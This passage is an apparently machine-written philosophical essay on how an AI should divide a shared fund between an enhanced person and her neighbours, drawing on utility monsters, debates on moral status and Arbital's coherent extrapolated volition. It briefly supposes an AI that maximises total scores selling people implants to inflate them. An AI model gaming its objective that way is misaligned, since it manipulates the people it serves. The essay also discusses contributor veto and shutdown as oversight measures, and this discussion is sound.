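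Things that go together in ordinary cases often do not in extreme ones. In most classes the pupils who read a lot also understand a lot, but the pupil who reads most may not be the one who understands most. Similarly, two neighbours who both value beauty and kindness might want to fill the world with quite different things after great enhancement. If two enhanced neighbours disagreed about whether to spend a shared fund on a nature reserve, the others could not settle the matter by deferring to whoever was cleverest.

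A reply to Carlsmith in *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* objects that his reasoning would make ordinary population growth bad for everyone already alive, because newcomers also have different values and reduce other people's share of power. The commenter doubts that people would be better off, even selfishly, with 800 million people on Earth than with 8 billion. This is more reassuring about newcomers with ordinary abilities and an ordinary say in decisions than about Mara, who takes the whole fund.

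### Having more at stake

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains far more from any resource than other people lose by giving it up. Utilitarianism, the theory that we should always maximise total welfare, implies that we should give the monster everything, which Nozick meant as an objection to the theory. Mara is a mild utility monster with her score of 20, though she would have received nothing if it had been 9.

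The AI has good reason to doubt the 20. Comparing one person's earlier and later selves was already hard, and Mara and her neighbours have no shared memory that could help. She might also be exaggerating.

Still, an enhanced person could really have more at stake. Someone who expects to live another thousand years loses more years by dying today than someone who expects another forty. If Mara felt pain twenty times as intensely as her neighbours, most people would give her the only dose of a painkiller. But giving up one dose is very different from giving up the fund every year. The monster is alarming mainly because it wins every time, so an AI could count greater need in a single case while limiting how much anyone receives overall.

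Strong feelings could also count through something like Bostrom's imaginary parliament, which Arbital applies to whole populations. A small group that cared a lot about protecting animals could use most of its influence on that issue and get its way, if most other people cared little either way.

Suppose Mara and her ten neighbours make twelve decisions a year, and each person has twelve votes to spread across them. If the neighbours each put one vote on every decision, each decision gets ten votes. Mara can win one by putting all twelve of her votes on it, but she will lose the other eleven. The AI only has to know what she cares about most, not whether she feels twenty times as strongly as her neighbours or half as strongly.

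### Whether enhancement could raise moral status

A being's moral status is how much it counts in its own right. Most people think we may sacrifice a mouse for reasons that would never justify sacrificing a person. If the implant similarly raised Mara's moral status above her neighbours', her interests could take priority even when she knew no more than they did and had no more to lose.

The philosopher Allen Buchanan argued in 2009 that this is unlikely. On the view he favours, people have their status because they can act on reasons and hold one another accountable. This capacity works as a threshold, so everyone who has enough of it has the same status. Some people already reason much better than others without having a stronger right to life. In a passage that Agar quotes, Buchanan says that improving the capacity further would presumably produce "an enhanced person, not a new kind of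 being". If he is right, Mara's neighbours remain her equals in status however clever she becomes.

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, thinks a higher moral status than ours is at least conceivable. He notes that few people believe it is always wrong to sacrifice an innocent person, and supposes we agree that killing one is permissible only if it is the sole way to save about 1,000 others from being murdered. He then imagines "supra-persons", whose minds exceed ours by more than ours exceed those of the highest animals, and whose lives are richer and longer. He finds it plausible that it could be permissible to kill one ordinary person to save only 950 or 900 supra-persons, and that killing one supra-person might require saving 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

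McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having our present capacities to a greater degree would not raise anyone's status. But self-consciousness and the ability to act on reasons seem to have emerged as simpler animal capacities improved together, so further improvements might produce something equally new. A supra-person might directly experience other people's mental states while reflecting on them from her own point of view. McMahan thinks the belief that everyone above our threshold would be equal looks "too congenial to be true", though he concedes that his speculations prove nothing.

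On McMahan's figures, the unenhanced would lose a little protection in rare catastrophes. But his reasoning also affects people alive today, because if greater mental capacity could give someone a higher status than ours, it becomes harder to explain why people with severe cognitive disabilities have the same status as everyone else. Anyone who is sure of their equal status has a reason to doubt that supra-persons would have a higher status than ours.

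Agar argues that a higher moral status is probably possible as well as conceivable. In reply to Buchanan, he borrows Thomas Douglas's idea of a weak threshold, beyond which moderate improvements make no difference to status but large ones might. A language school, for example, puts students with a range of abilities into its intermediate class but also has an advanced class. Similarly, all human beings who can reason might belong to one class, with another above it. Agar thinks we can't describe the higher class because anyone who properly understood the reasoning it required would already belong to it.

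Agar argues that a moral status above that of persons probably exists. Rocks have no moral status, sentient animals have some, and persons have more. Since practical reasoning has no upper limit, he thinks it unlikely that nothing ranks above us. Three levels are little evidence for a fourth. Agar also expects enhanced beings to recognise the higher status, but they would be biased because it would give them privileges, and unenhanced people have the opposite bias.

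### What higher status would mean for everyone else

Agar draws a much bleaker conclusion for the unenhanced than McMahan does. Most people think we may sometimes kill one person to prevent a disaster, but not to gain a benefit such as a new medicine. We allow lethal experiments on monkeys for such benefits. Agar considers two explanations for why people have this protection. One is that they can reason, in which case Mara's neighbours keep it after she gets her implant. The other is that nobody ranks above them, in which case the first beings with higher status, whom he calls post-persons, could rightly experiment on everyone else.

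He prefers the second explanation because we already use things at each level to benefit those at the level above, as when we feed carrots to rabbits or test drugs on monkeys. He also expects the unenhanced to get little in return, since a monkey used in research on Parkinson's disease would not get the resulting treatment before human patients. He therefore thinks it would be wrong to risk creating post-persons.

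The first explanation seems better. Nothing about the neighbours changes when Mara has her operation, and it would be strange if their right not to be experimented on depended on whether a cleverer being existed.

Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, agrees with Agar that a higher moral status is possible but disagrees that creating post-persons would be wrong. Agar compares people living alongside post-persons to monkeys living alongside people. But people often mistreat monkeys, whereas Agar assumes that post-persons would treat everyone exactly as morality requires. A fairer comparison would be with monkeys in a world where people treated them only in justified ways, and those monkeys might be no worse off than if people had never existed.

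Douglas adds that even if the unenhanced did lose overall, the value of post-persons' lives might outweigh the loss. He imagines an observer deciding whether to add people to a world that contains only other animals. Adding them would harm the animals, but it is not clearly wrong. The same reasoning might justify creating post-persons, though in that case the unenhanced would still be worse off.

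Brennan mentions an argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement could lower someone's moral status. Because the theory is so unsettled, the AI should treat Mara and her neighbours as equals. It can't identify any capacity of hers that would put her in a different class, and a mistake in her favour could deprive other people of their basic protections.

### Dividing the fund

Different procedures would divide the $110,000 very differently.

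| Procedure | Library | Mathematics centre |
|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's stated scores | $0 | $110,000 |
| Equal weight, majority decides | $110,000 | $0 |
| Equal weight, each person directs a share | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| 30% guaranteed to each group, scores decide the rest | $33,000 | $77,000 |
| 30% guaranteed to each group, majority decides the rest | $77,000 | $33,000 |
| Equal shares fixed before the operation | $100,000 | $10,000 |

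Equal weight per person is the easiest rule to explain, and Arbital recommends it for coherent extrapolated volition. Everyone now alive would count, including young children and people who have never heard of AI. But a commenter there points out that this greatly reduces the influence of people who are already powerful, and they may then refuse to cooperate. Someone who mainly wanted to avoid conflict would give each person enough influence to keep them from leaving. If Mara earned most of the fund's money, she might leave over a $10,000 share.

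A protected minimum gives both sides something, however the rest is decided. It also favours small groups, since here one enhanced person would direct at least $33,000. People therefore have a reason to split into smaller groups. If a neighbour with a musical implant claimed to be a third group, the three guarantees would use up 90% of the fund.

It helps to fix shares before the operation, because nobody yet knows what the enhanced person will want. Arbital compares this to two scientists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Neither would let the other program an answer into an AI, but both could agree to have the AI follow the evidence. Similarly, the eleven neighbours could agree on how to divide the fund while they all still want a library.

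An early agreement doesn't guarantee equal shares, though. Suppose all eleven know that one of them, chosen at random, will receive the implant. If each maximises her expected score, the centre is worth 1/11 × 2,200 = 200 to her and the library 10/11 × 110 = 100, so they will all vote for the centre, which gives the enhanced person everything. If they judge by their present values, the centre is worth nothing to any of them and they will choose the library. So the AI still has to decide whether to count scores that only the implant would create.

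Fixed shares also cause trouble when the population changes. If Mara had four enhanced children, equal weight would give her family 5 of 15 shares, or about $36,700. Under the fixed agreement, the five of them would still direct only $10,000. This protects the neighbours from being outnumbered, but the children never agreed to it. The neighbours could require a majority of each group to approve any change to the shares.

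None of these rules prevents a large majority from doing something terrible. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of people, even after idealisation, would endorse owning artificial people as slaves. It suggests letting the people who contributed to the AI accept or reject the result, but not edit it. If they rejected it, the AI would recalculate, leaving out anyone who would ignore other people's wishes if given unchecked power. If they rejected the new result too, the AI would shut down. Mara's neighbours could have a similar vote on the AI's plans, which would protect them from the worst outcomes without letting them manage every detail.

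### Enhancement as a way to gain weight

Adding up scores also rewards people for changing themselves. Suppose one neighbour gets an implant that makes him care about the library 25 times as much. The library's total for each $1,000 rises to 9 + 25 = 34, so it gets the whole fund. Mara can win the fund back only with an implant that raises her score above 34. The neighbours could keep getting stronger implants for years, or they could lie about their scores instead. An AI built to maximise the total would also have a reason to sell them implants, because each implant raises the total.

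Equal shares remove this incentive, since no one gets a bigger share by wanting something more. But if enhancement raised moral status, people would have another reason to seek it. Douglas observes that it would be harder to justify sacrificing people who became post-persons. Others might then feel they had to enhance themselves too, to stay safe.

Any division of the fund also depends on both sides continuing to respect it. Blackford worries that ordinary people and posthumans might lose the spontaneous empathy that human beings now commonly feel for one another. Cooperation could then break down, leading to hostility or even civil strife. He takes this as a reason to be careful about which radical enhancements people introduce and how suddenly. Mara has already lost some empathy for her neighbours, since she no longer cares whether their children can read.

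A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* argues that a greatly enhanced mind would have to keep caring about people who could no longer be its intellectual partners. General kindness might not be enough, because a kind mind could decide that new beings would make better use of everyone's resources. The commenter would instead look for someone who has kept difficult promises without expecting a reward. The neighbours could ask Mara, while she is still a teacher, to promise to respect the agreed shares. They know better than any AI how well she has kept past promises.
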